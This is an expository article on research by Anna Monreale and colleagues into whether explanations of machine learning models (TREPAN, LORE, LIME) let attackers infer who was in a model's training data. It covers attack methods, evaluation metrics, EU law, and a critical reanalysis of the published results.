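# Anna Monreale's research on the privacy exposure created by model explanations

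## Why can explaining a model put its training data at risk?

Anna Monreale is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa who works on data privacy and explainable artificial intelligence, which develops ways to give people reasons for the outputs of machine learning models. Since 2022 she has studied, chiefly with Francesca Naretto and Fosca Giannotti, the risk that an explanation of a model could help an outsider find out whose data trained it. Naretto is the first author of the main papers.

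Suppose a lender trains a model to decide on new loan applications, using the records of several thousand past customers, including their age, income, debts and whether they repaid. The model is accurate, but nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions, so the lender also publishes a small decision tree that imitates it. The tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about an applicant that ends in "grant" or "refuse". The customer records never leave the lender's computers, but the shape of the tree depends on them, and someone who has both the tree and one person's details might be able to work out that this person was among the customers.

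### Black boxes and their explainers

The lender's model is a black box. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) use the term in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* for a complex classifier whose internals are either unknown or known but impossible for a human to interpret. Neural networks are an example, as are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A random forest can be a black box even when its internals are known, because no one can keep hundreds of trees in mind at once.

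An explainer is a method that gives reasons for a black box's decisions. Some explainers, such as the widely used SHAP, attach a score to each input variable. Monreale and her co-authors mostly study explainers that build a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the black box. A good surrogate has high fidelity, meaning it nearly always gives the same output as the black box, including its mistakes. A global explainer describes the black box's behaviour as a whole, and in this research it is a single surrogate tree like the lender's. A local explainer explains one decision, such as the refusal of a particular applicant.

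TREPAN, the global explainer in these studies, dates from the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik designed it to make neural networks readable (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). It starts from the records used to train the black box and replaces their true outcomes with the black box's decisions. A customer who repaid in full is therefore labelled "refuse" if the model would have refused her. The tree then grows by splitting the records on tests such as whether at least two of three listed conditions hold.

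In ordinary tree-building, only a handful of records reach any one branch after several splits, which leaves very little data for choosing the next question. TREPAN adds artificial records. It generates customers who satisfy all the conditions leading to the branch, obtains the black box's decision for each, and uses the real and artificial records together to choose the split. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples for every split. To decide which branch to grow next, they multiplied the estimated fraction of cases that reach a branch by the fraction of those cases on which the tree and network still disagree, and took the branch with the highest product. Growth stops when a branch appears to contain only one outcome or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in their experiments. On four datasets, including one of 303 heart-disease records, the finished trees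 agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test cases.

TREPAN creates artificial records by drawing each variable's value from that variable's distribution in the training data. This matters for privacy because the customers' records then influence the tree in two ways, as examples and as the basis for the artificial records.

LORE, the local explainer, does not need the training records. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, including Monreale and Giannotti, based it on the intuition that a black box whose overall behaviour is very complex may still follow a simple pattern close to any one record. Given an applicant's record, LORE generates artificial neighbours, which are records that resemble it in most respects. It finds them with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates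 and keeps the best. Half of the search looks for neighbours that receive the same decision as the applicant and half for neighbours that receive the opposite one, so that the sample covers both sides of the decision boundary. LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and derives the explanation from the tree.

Guidotti and his co-authors give the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule behind the refusal has three conditions: aged 25 or under, no job, and an amount above 5,000. LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which state what would have to change to reverse the decision. This applicant would get the loan if he were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if he had a job as a clerk and owned a car. A counterfactual rule should change as few conditions as possible, because advice to change everything is of little use. The version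 of LORE in the later privacy studies repeats the procedure on several sets of neighbours and combines the small trees, which makes the explanations more stable.

Almost all the information LORE uses about the training data comes from the black box's decisions. LORE also takes as known the permitted range of each variable and possibly the variables' distribution.

### What an attacker can learn

A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given record is a member, meaning that it was in the model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the tendency of models to behave differently on their training records than on new ones. A common cause is overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training records along with the general pattern. The lender's model might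 return "will repay" with 99 per cent confidence for a past customer in its training data and 70 per cent for a new applicant in similar circumstances. The attacker submits a record and passes the resulting probabilities to a second model trained to recognise the difference. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94 per cent against models that Google's commercial service had trained on retail purchases, and its accuracy exceeded 70 per cent on hospital discharge records from Texas.

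The attacker in this scenario already has the person's whole record, so the attack reveals only that the record was in the training data. How much that matters depends on the dataset. If a model for setting the dose of a medicine was trained only on patients with a certain disease, the attacker learns that the person has the disease. The same would hold for a model trained only on people in default. The lender's dataset covers all its customers, so membership reveals only that someone once borrowed there, although a person may want to keep that private too.

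Membership inference measures exactly the extra exposure that a person faces by being in the training data, which a model's maker can hope to limit. A model can also give away information about people outside that data. Suppose the lender's model shows that people with five credit cards rarely repay. Anyone can now draw a conclusion about any holder of five cards, including people who never dealt with the lender. Shokri and his co-authors point out that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent inferences of this kind, because they follow from facts about the whole population.

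Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti observe in *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers* that an explainer is a function learned from the predictions of a black box, which itself learned from private data, so the explainer could leak information about those data. Naretto and Monreale write in their lecture slides *Privacy, Explainable AI* that "Explainers are themselves Machine Learning models, even if interpretable!" An attack that works on a black box is therefore worth trying on its explainer.

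This shows that a leak is possible, but publishing an explanation does not always add to the risk. Anyone who can query the black box without limit could build LORE's trees themselves, so publishing the trees would reveal nothing they could not already obtain. Publication can reveal more when the explainer is TREPAN, whose tree grows directly on the training records, or when outsiders cannot query the black box freely, as is ordinarily the case. For example, a lender may tell applicants only yes or no, while a tree can also give the proportion of each outcome at the end of every branch. Naretto and colleagues note in the 2025 article that an explainer may return confidence values where the black box returns none. To test whether the exposure really grows, the group built REVEAL, a procedure that attacks a black box and its explainer and compares the results.

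### Duties to protect and duties to explain

Under European law, the lender must protect the personal data of the customers whose records trained the model, and must also explain its decisions to the applicants it rejects. These are mostly different people, so an explanation given to an applicant may compromise the privacy of those customers.

The duty to protect personal data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that the national authorities should assess them case by case (EDPB, 2024). For a model to qualify as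 anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it must be insignificant. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, a legal summary of the opinion, lists membership inference among the extraction methods to consider. A surrogate tree grown on customers' records is itself a model trained on personal data, so the same test seems to apply to it.

The duty to explain also begins with the GDPR. Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, and in 2018 Guidotti and colleagues still wrote of a "so-called" right to explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of the doubt in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month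 contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too low. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly what a counterfactual rule describes.

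The dispute also involved other people's data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should provide a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, all calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check her own. If a company believes that an explanation contains protected data of third parties, the Court requires it to submit the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. This procedure suits a list of scores, but it is less clear how it would work for a decision tree, where third parties' data leaves only a statistical trace that nobody notices without running an attack.

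Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person requesting the explanation must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right. It probably matters most when a loan officer makes a decision using a model's output, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those based solely on automated processing.

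Monreale's papers describe the Act at an earlier stage. The introduction to the 2025 article, which the journal received in March 2024, still calls it a proposal. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new regulation did not amend Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it is uncertain how widely Article 86 applies in practice until the end of 2027, because the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act also does not apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, with special provision for those that public authorities use. A private lender with an old model may therefore owe its applicants an explanation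 only under the GDPR.

Both laws concern individual decisions, and to that extent they favour local explainers over global ones. Neither requires anyone to publish a decision tree of the whole model.

### Monreale's path to the question

Monreale came to the subject from privacy research. She took her doctorate at Pisa in 2011, held research grants there on privacy-preserving data mining, and has been an associate professor since December 2020. *Anna Monreale's Curriculum Vitae* lists privacy risk assessment first among her research topics, and several of her best-known papers concern data on people's movements. Researchers in this area commonly measure risk by considering what an attacker could do. PRUDEnce, a framework by her co-author Pratesi and colleagues, generates all the background knowledge that an adversary might have about the people in a dataset and uses the worst case as the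 measure of risk. REVEAL applies a similar approach to models.

Monreale's work on explanation includes LORE and a widely read survey of methods for explaining black boxes, both from 2018. Her CV also lists the relationship between privacy, fairness and explainability as a separate research topic, which includes the papers on explainers.

The earliest of them is a three-page paper from 2022, *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers*. Naretto and colleagues stated the idea and proposed a way to compare an attack on the explainer with an attack on the black box. They tried it on two datasets with a random forest and two kinds of surrogate, TREPAN and an ordinary decision tree. Naretto and Monreale (2022) presented the full method in a conference paper, *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers*, still covering only global explainers and using the original attack by Shokri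 and his co-authors.

Naretto (2023) extended this research to local explainers in *Explainable AI methods and their interplay with privacy protection*, a doctoral thesis that Giannotti and Monreale supervised. Naretto introduced REVEAL under that name, proposed a new membership inference attack and reworked LORE to make its explanations more stable. She also used explanations to support privacy, with a system called Expert that predicts how exposed people are through their mobility data and explains the prediction to them.

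The 2025 journal article puts global and local explainers in one framework, using random forests and neural networks as the black boxes, and explains the legal motivation. It also considers a wider range of attackers, the least informed of whom knows only the number of variables in the training data.

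## How do Monreale and her co-authors measure what an explainer reveals?

Monreale and her co-authors apply REVEAL to black boxes whose training records they know, so they can check how many of those records each attack identifies. Because the result depends on the attack, they use three that require the attacker to know different amounts in advance.

### Three attackers, each knowing less

The best-informed attacker uses MIA, the group's name for the original attack by Shokri and colleagues. Training an attack requires examples of how a model treats members and non-members, but the attacker does not know who the black box's members are. Shokri and his co-authors solved this with shadow models, which imitate the black box. The attacker gathers or invents records, obtains the black box's decision for each, and trains a shadow model on some of them, so the attacker knows which records are its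 members. The shadow model's confidence scores, labelled IN for members and OUT for the records left out, become the training data for an attack model. Each possible decision has its own attack model, so the lender's case would need one for "grant" and one for "refuse".

The method assumes that similar models trained on similar records behave in similar ways. For each attack, Naretto and colleagues used six shadow models that imitate the black box. Their attack models distinguished the shadow models' training records from other records with over 94 per cent accuracy, but accuracy can be much lower against the black box itself.

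How well a shadow model imitates the black box depends on the attacker's records. In the group's "noise" dataset, the attacker has real records from the same source as the training data, with 10 per cent noise added, but none that were used in training. In the "random" dataset, the attacker knows only how many variables a record has and makes up the values. Naretto and her co-authors call the first setting unrealistic and use it as the worst case for privacy.

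MIA does not work if the black box returns only a decision. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) replaces the missing confidence score with a measure of how often the decision stays the same when a record is altered slightly, many times. The idea is that a model's decisions are more stable around the records it was trained on, so a stable label suggests a member. The attack did as well as attacks that use confidence scores, so hiding the scores gives a company little protection. In the version that Monreale's group uses, the attacker trains one shadow model, measures the stability of the label for its members and non-members, and picks the threshold that best separates the two. This attacker still needs statistics about the training data, because the alterations have to suit each variable's distribution.

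The least-informed attacker uses ALOA, the agnostic label-only attack. Rizzo, Monreale and Naretto (2023), in *Agnostic Label-Only Membership Inference Attack*, removed the need for statistics. The attacker has to know the input format and the possible decisions, which any user of an online service would know, and can train the shadow model on random records.

### How ALOA judges one record

ALOA alters each value in a record by a random percentage of that value, between 10 and 50 per cent, and adds or subtracts the change with equal probability. A value of zero would never move under this rule, so the procedure replaces it with a random number. After 1,000 repetitions the attacker has 1,000 neighbours of the record. Its robustness score is

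score = (neighbours that receive the same label as the record) ÷ 1,000

where the labels come from the shadow model. If the shadow model and the black box disagree about the record itself, the score is 0.

Suppose a past customer of the lender is 40, with an income of €30,000 and debts of €8,000, and the black box would grant her a loan. One of her neighbours might be 32 (20 per cent less), with an income of €33,000 (10 per cent more) and debts of €12,000 (50 per cent more). The shadow model also grants her the loan, and does the same for 870 of her 1,000 neighbours, so her score is 0.87. If 0.80 was the threshold that best separated the shadow model's members from its non-members, the attacker correctly concludes that she was in the training data.

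The attacker can also mistake a wealthy man who has never dealt with the lender for a member. All his neighbours are wealthy too, so the shadow model grants all 1,000 loans and his score is 1. A label can be stable because the model was trained on the record or because the record is far from the boundary between the two decisions, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

In the formula in Naretto's thesis, only the shadow model labels the neighbours, so the attacker needs just one query to the black box for each person tested. The drawback is that anything the black box has retained about that person affects the score only through this query and the shadow model's imitation of the black box.

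Rizzo and colleagues tested ALOA on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One of their datasets was Adult, a standard collection of 48,842 records with details such as age and job, which models use to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. They trained each black box once to generalise well and once to overfit. On the overfitted models, ALOA's accuracy was 54 per cent for a decision tree, 55 per cent for a random forest and 60 per cent for a neural network, the same as the label-only attack. On the models that generalised well, ALOA did slightly better than the label-only attack, with 52 or 53 per cent against 50 or 51.

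The largest gain over the label-only attack on any dataset was three points, which Naretto considers significant for a privacy assessment. Part of that gain depended on the attacker having statistically realistic shadow records. With random ones, ALOA's accuracy on the well-generalised neural network for Adult fell from 53 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, though the results for overfitted models hardly changed. MIA was still much stronger against overfitted random forests, with 61 per cent accuracy on Adult compared with ALOA's 55, and 88 compared with 63 on an artificial dataset. ALOA's main advantage is that almost anyone could carry it out.

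### From three attacks to one comparison

REVEAL has three modules. Attack-Training generates a set of records that fits the attacker's knowledge, obtains labels for them from both the black box and the explainer, and trains one attack on each set of labels. Attack-Application runs both attacks on the same test records. Attack-Evaluation compares the verdicts with the truth and subtracts the black box's result from the explainer's. It does so for several measures, but Naretto and colleagues rely mainly on recall, the share of true members that an attack identifies as members. The change in recall is

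ΔR = recall of the attack on the explainer − recall of the attack on the black box.

In both cases, a member is a record from the black box's training data. If the attack on the lender's model finds 50 out of 100 past customers and the attack on the published tree finds 70, ΔR is 0.20. Naretto and her co-authors take a positive value to mean that the explainer increases the exposure, zero to mean that it does not, and a negative value as a sign that it reduces the risk by confusing the attack.

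This last interpretation seems right only if the explainer replaces the black box. An attacker who can still query the black box can ignore the explainer, so publishing it cannot make that attacker weaker. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, compares an attacker who has both the predictions and the explanation with the same attacker who has only the predictions. REVEAL compares the black box and the explainer as separate targets, and ΔR does not cover an attacker who uses both.

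A global explainer such as TREPAN's tree can label any record, so the attacker can treat it like a black box. A local explainer such as LORE describes the black box only near one record. Naretto and her co-authors therefore assume that the attacker has collected many local surrogates that together cover the black box's decision boundary, and they train a separate attack on each. These attacks may disagree about a given person, and REVEAL combines them in two steps.

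The first step keeps only the most confident attacks. For MIA, confidence is the gap between the probabilities of IN and OUT, and an attack stays if its gap is at least one standard deviation above the average. Suppose five attacks put the probability of membership at 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.95. The gaps are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.90, with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, so only the last attack stays. For the label-only attack and ALOA, confidence is the distance between the robustness score and the threshold, and the cut-off is the "elbow", the point where the curve of sorted distances bends most sharply.

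The second step is a majority vote among the remaining attacks. In the example, a single attack's result classifies the person as a member, although the other four are evenly split.

The voting rule does not account for how close a person's record is to the area that a surrogate describes. A surrogate may give very stable labels far outside that area, where there is no reason to expect it to resemble the black box. A weak result against local explainers could therefore be due to the voting rule as well as the explainers.

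### Why recall needs a false-positive rate beside it

Recall tends to rise whenever an attacker labels more records as members, even without better evidence. For example, an attacker who labels every record as a member has a recall of 1 but has learned nothing. Measuring whether the evidence has improved therefore also requires the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members.

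In the tests in Naretto's thesis, ALOA had a recall of 1.00 against the overfitted neural network for Adult, but an accuracy of only 60 per cent. Half the test records were members, so ALOA must have labelled about 80 per cent of the non-members as members too. Among the models that generalised well, recall was 0.81 for the decision tree and 0.51 for the random forest, but accuracy was 52 per cent for both. The attack was equally poor at telling members from non-members for these two models, despite the 0.30 difference in recall.

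Naretto and colleagues preferred recall to accuracy because accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, whereas recall measures how many members an attack identifies, which they say an attack should maximise. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to accuracy in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, but they want an attack to identify many members "while incurring few false-positives", a condition missing from the argument for ΔR.

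The REVEAL results do include precision, the share of records called members that really are members. Precision takes false positives into account, but it also depends on the make-up of the test set. If 80 per cent of the test records are members, an attacker who picks records at random already has a precision of 0.80. The false-positive rate follows from recall and precision only if the share of members, m, is known:

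false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × m ÷ (1 − m)

Naretto and her co-authors report neither m nor the false-positive rates in their 2025 article, which affects how its results should be read. In one experiment, they used ALOA with the noise dataset against a neural network trained on Adult. Recall was 0.53 for the network and 0.79 for its TREPAN tree, while precision fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78. The ΔR of 0.26 looks like a substantial leak.

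The following calculation uses their figures, though they do not make it themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 test records, of which 700 are members. The attack on the network finds 371 members, or 53 per cent of the 700. At a precision of 0.81, it must have labelled about 458 records as members, so 87 of the 300 non-members were false alarms, a rate of 0.29. For the tree, the same calculation gives 553 members found and 156 false alarms, a rate of 0.52. Recall minus the false-positive rate is 0 on average for an attacker who guesses and 1 for a perfect attack. This difference is 0.24 for the network and 0.27 for the tree, so nearly all of the apparent increase disappears.

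| Share of members in the test set | False-positive rate, network | False-positive rate, tree | Recall minus false-positive rate, network | Recall minus false-positive rate, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

If members and non-members were equally common, the tree would be considerably more exposed than the network. If 80 per cent were members, the attack on the tree would be worse than guessing. The tree and the network would be equally exposed if about 73 per cent were members. That figure is rough because the precision of the attack on the tree had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the three rounds of testing.

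A share near 70 per cent is plausible. In the tests of ALOA, Naretto trained each black box on 70 per cent of the records set aside for it and kept the rest for testing, and the later experiments may have used the same split. We could calculate m from the attacks' accuracy, precision and recall. REVEAL computes accuracy, but the article's tables of attack results omit it.

In practice, members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might test. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, assume a share of 10 per cent. They require a precision of at least 95 per cent, because below that level a person identified by the attack could plausibly deny having been in the data. With the false-positive rates from the 70 per cent case, precision in such a population would be about 0.17 for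 the attack on the network and 0.14 for the attack on the tree, so most of the people identified as members by either attack would not be members. Reaching 95 per cent precision with a recall of 0.79 would require a false-positive rate below half a per cent.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1 per cent, and reporting an attack's recall at that rate. They tried this on a simple attack against an image classifier. The attack's accuracy on balanced data was 60 per cent, the same as ALOA's best result on Adult, but it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Oksuz and colleagues recommend the same practice for attacks that use explanations, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and, if the test set is large enough, 0.1 per cent or lower.

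REVEAL could adopt this without changing its three modules. The experimenters know who the members are, so they could tighten each attack's threshold until only 1 per cent of non-members pass it, and then subtract one recall from the other. This may be difficult with ALOA, because if more than 1 per cent of non-members are easy cases like the wealthy man, with a score of exactly 1, no threshold can exclude them without excluding everyone. Two of REVEAL's three attacks, including ALOA, are label-only, and according to *OSLO* (2024), which presents a newer attack of this type, existing ones struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates.

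## Do explainers reveal more than the models they explain?

In the 2025 experiments, Naretto and colleagues usually identified more members by attacking TREPAN's trees than by attacking the black boxes, and usually fewer by attacking LORE's trees. They conclude that global explainers raise privacy exposure, while local ones leave it unchanged or lower it. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than the largest numbers make it seem, and research on other local explainers casts doubt on the second.

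The group used three datasets. Adult is the census dataset on which they had tested ALOA. Bank holds 150,000 records of bank customers, with ten numerical variables such as monthly income and number of open loans, and the models classify each customer as a good or bad creditor. Synth is artificial, with 30,000 records, 30 variables and three classes. On each dataset the group trained a random forest and a neural network and explained both with TREPAN and LORE. They ran each of the three attacks twice, once assuming the attacker had noisy real records and once assuming the attacker had only random ones. This gives 36 comparisons for each explainer.

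### Global explainers

Recall was higher for TREPAN's tree than for the black box in 31 of the 36 comparisons, equal in three and lower in two. Naretto and Monreale had already found in 2022, using only MIA, that tree-based global explainers increase exposure.

The largest rises in 2025 also came from MIA. With noisy data, its recall rose from 0.25 for the Bank network to 0.72 for the tree that explains it. With random data, recall rose from 0.36 to 0.77 for the Adult forest and from 0.33 to 0.90 for the Synth network. Other rises were small, such as from 0.67 to 0.72 for the Adult forest with noisy data. In 11 of the 31 cases, the rise was 0.04 or less, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between the three rounds of testing.

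The size of the rise depends heavily on the attack. With noisy data, MIA found only a quarter of the members in the Bank network, but the label-only attack found 77 per cent and ALOA 78 per cent. Against the tree, the label-only attack found 78 per cent and ALOA 80 per cent. The tree therefore added about two percentage points for an attacker who could choose among the three attacks, although ΔR under MIA is 0.47.

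The averages below, calculated from the article's recalls, show that this case is not unusual. Each covers the three datasets, both types of black box and both types of attacker's data. The ordinary decision trees are a control. The group trained them on the true outcomes, so they do not explain any black box.

| Attack | Black boxes | Ordinary decision trees | TREPAN | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
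| MIA | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Label-only | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| ALOA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Average recall against TREPAN's trees is about the same for all three attacks. The differences in ΔR come almost entirely from the black boxes, against which MIA does poorly, especially with random data. A large ΔR can therefore mean that the attack was a poor choice for the black box. PRUDEnce, the earlier framework for datasets, avoids this problem by measuring worst-case risk. If we likewise take the highest recall that any of the three attacks reached on each target, TREPAN's trees raise recall by about 0.065 on average. The rise exceeds 0.10 in three of the 12 combinations of dataset, black box and attacker's data, and is largest for the Adult network with random data, at 0.25.

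MIA's average recall against the ordinary trees is 0.77, nearly the same as against TREPAN's trees, which suggests that imitating a black box has little to do with the leak. MIA seems to identify more members when it attacks a single tree grown on the training records than when it attacks a forest or a neural network, whether or not the tree was built to explain a black box. A lender that replaced its black box with a readable tree might therefore expose its customers about as much as one that published a tree to explain the black box.

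Some of the large rises also brought many more false alarms. Judging by the precision figures, for every 1,000 members in the test set, MIA found 250 when attacking the Bank network, with about 66 false alarms, and 720 when attacking its tree, with about 388. If more than about 60 per cent of the test records were members, the attacker could have found the extra 470 with fewer false alarms by picking more records at random. The rise for the Adult forest with random data is more convincing, because recall doubled while precision stayed almost the same (0.77 for the forest and 0.79 for the tree). Random picking would match it only if about 80 per cent of the test records were members.

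The tree scored lower in two cases, both involving ALOA and the Synth network. Recall fell from 0.90 to 0.83 with noisy data and from 0.89 to 0.86 with random data, although the article prints the second difference as +0.03. TREPAN also performed worst on this network, so its tree may have lost some of the information the network retained about its training records.

Naretto and colleagues used a Nemenyi test to check whether the differences in the attacks' average ranks could be due to chance. The three attacks on TREPAN ranked above the three on the black boxes, but the group reports no statistical difference among the attacks.

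### Local explainers

For LORE, the group clustered each dataset's test set and took several records from each cluster, so that every part of the dataset was represented. LORE used 10,000 artificial neighbours for each record. Its surrogates agreed with the black box 97 per cent of the time on average, so poor imitation alone does not explain a weak attack on LORE.

Recall was lower for LORE than for the black box in 23 of the 36 comparisons, equal in two and higher in 11. The label-only attack and ALOA account for most of the decreases, and had higher recall against LORE in only two of their 24 comparisons. With noisy data, for example, the label-only attack found 76 per cent of the members in the Bank forest but 52 per cent through LORE. MIA had higher recall against LORE in nine of its 12 comparisons, including the Bank network with noisy data, where recall rose from 25 to 69 per cent,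 almost as large a rise as TREPAN's.

These counts use differences recomputed from the recalls, because nine of the printed ΔR values for LORE do not match the recomputed ones. Six of those nine have the wrong sign.

| Black box, attack and attacker's data | Recall, LORE | Recall, black box | ΔR, recomputed | ΔR, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth network, MIA, noisy | 0.70 | 0.88 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
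| Synth network, label-only, noisy | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Synth forest, ALOA, noisy | 0.76 | 0.62 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Bank network, label-only, noisy | 0.48 | 0.77 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Adult network, label-only, random | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Adult forest, ALOA, random | 0.66 | 0.78 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Adult network, ALOA, random | 0.38 | 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Synth network, ALOA, random | 0.60 | 0.89 | −0.29 | −0.10 |
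| Bank network, MIA, random | 0.90 | 0.23 | +0.67 | −0.13 |

In the last row, either the recall or the difference could be wrong. A ΔR of −0.13 would require a recall of 0.10 for LORE. The article also gives a precision of 0.34 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.46. With that precision, a recall of 0.90 would produce an F1 of 0.49, which is much closer to the reported score than the 0.15 that a recall of 0.10 would produce.

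The corrections slightly strengthen the general finding that LORE lowers recall, since the printed values show 13 increases and 21 decreases. They matter more for MIA. Naretto and colleagues write that MIA gives a positive ΔR in every configuration with noisy data, but the Synth network is an exception. They also describe exposure under MIA as lower with random data. If the recall of 0.90 is right, however, that setting has the largest rise for either explainer, 0.67, and MIA's average recall is 0.63 against LORE and 0.55 against the black boxes. If the true recall was 0.10, LORE's average falls to 0.56 and the increase almost disappears. The claim that local explainers do not add to exposure is therefore reasonably well supported for the label-only attack and ALOA, but for MIA it depends on a single doubtful figure.

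MIA's gains against LORE are not convincing evidence of a leak either. On Adult with noisy data, its recall rose from 0.53 for the network to 0.70 for LORE, but its precision fell from 0.79 to 0.30. For every 1,000 members, the attack correctly identified 170 more but wrongly flagged about 1,500 more non-members. The LORE figures are possible only if at most 38 per cent of the test records were members, whereas the group's usual split would suggest 70 per cent. The article may contain further misprints, or the group may have used a different test set for LORE.

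The attack on LORE also needs many explanations. The group repeated ALOA with noisy data while increasing the number of explained records from 40 to 120. On all three datasets, the attack performed poorly with few explanations and improved until there were about 80, then levelled off. A rejected applicant receives one explanation, so an attacker would have to submit dozens of applications, pool other people's explanations or obtain the lender's files.

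A likely reason for the difference is that TREPAN fits its tree to the training records themselves, while LORE fits its surrogates to artificial ones. The ordinary trees are consistent with this inference, since they are also grown on the training records and the attacks find nearly as many members in them as in TREPAN's. LORE's surrogates are trees too, so the form of the model cannot be the whole explanation. The voting rule may also have weakened the attack on LORE. Attacking a global tree grown only on artificial records would help separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the training records.

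### What other groups have found

No other group seems to have repeated the test on global explainers. Oksuz and colleagues cover 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference, and their only example of a global explainer released to the public comes from Naretto's work. They find that no type of explanation is unsafe in every case. The risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker obtains it and what the attacker already knows.

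Researchers have studied local explanations much more, and the early results were reassuring about methods that resemble LORE. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examined explanations that score each input variable's influence on a decision. Widely varying scores suggest that a record is close to the boundary between two decisions, where non-members are more common. An attack based on this variation worked on shopping and hospital records when the scores came from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in each variable.

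When the explanations came from LIME, the attack did no better than guessing. LIME is a popular local explainer that queries the black box on artificial records near the one in question and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Shokri and colleagues argued that such methods resist the attack because they use artificial samples that differ from real data. They added that the same samples can make explanations less faithful to the model.

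More recent attacks have shown that LIME does leak. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested LIME and six other explainers on image classifiers. Its attack alters the pixels that the explanation marks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence changes. Altering the most important pixels generally lowers confidence more for members than for non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack found between 4.3 and 5.2 per cent of members on CIFAR-100, depending on the explainer, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for earlier attacks that used only the model's outputs.

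Most of that improvement came from the new attack, which still found 3.9 per cent of members when Liu and colleagues ran it without explanations. On the simpler CIFAR-10, explanations made a larger relative difference, raising the share of members found from 0.6 per cent to between 1.0 and 1.3 per cent. ΔR cannot isolate the effect of an explanation in this way because it compares two separate targets.

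Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, provide a closer test of LORE's apparent safety, because LIME also fits a surrogate to artificial neighbours. Their attack treats LIME's formula as a straight boundary between two decisions and calculates how far the record is from it:

distance = |LIME's score for the record − 0.5| ÷ length of LIME's weight vector

The formula multiplies each variable by its weight, and the decision changes at a score of 0.5. From about 30 records whose membership is already known, the attacker chooses a threshold and learns whether members are usually nearer to the boundary or farther from it. The attacker then needs only one explanation per person to infer membership.

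On test sets with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack using LIME explanations was right in 85 per cent of cases for shopping records, 71 per cent for location records and 64 per cent for Texas hospital records. An attack without explanations scored higher on all three, at 87, 89 and 80 per cent, but needed about 10,000 queries for each person. LIME's main contribution here was to reduce the number of queries. On the hospital records, the LIME attack was no more accurate than the simplest attack available, which labels a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly and scored 65 per cent.

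Counterfactual explanations leaked more. The distance between a record and its counterfactual also estimates how far the record is from the boundary. Hamdache and colleagues obtained their best results with Growing Spheres, which searches in widening rings around a record until it finds an artificial record that gets a different decision. The attack was right in 95 per cent of cases for the shopping records, 80 per cent for the location records and 82 per cent for the hospital records. The search also failed more often for members, probably because they were farther from the boundary, so the absence of a counterfactual can be evidence of membership.

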